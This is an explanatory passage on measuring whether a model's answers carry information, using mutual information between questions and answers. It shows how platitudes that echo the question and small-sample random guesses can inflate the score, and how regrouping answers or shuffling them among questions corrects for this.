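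A platitude can also contain details taken from the question. If the tester replaces Varnholt with an astronomer, "the natural world" might become "the night sky". The mutual information rises because the answer now reveals the scientist's field, but the reader still learns nothing about the birth date. The tester can avoid this by replacing Varnholt with other hydrologists instead, or by grouping answers by the date they give, which puts all the platitudes in a single "no date" group.

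In a small sample, random guesses can score the same as correct answers. Suppose a tester asks about eight scientists ten times each, and the model makes up a random twentieth-century date every time. Nearly all 80 dates will be different, so H(A) will be about 6.3 bits and H(A|Q) about 3.3. The difference is 3 bits, the same as for a model that always gives the correct date. The tester can correct for this by shuffling the answers among the questions and recalculating the difference. It will still be about 3 bits for the random dates, which shows that they never depended on the names, but it will fall to roughly half a bit for the correct dates.
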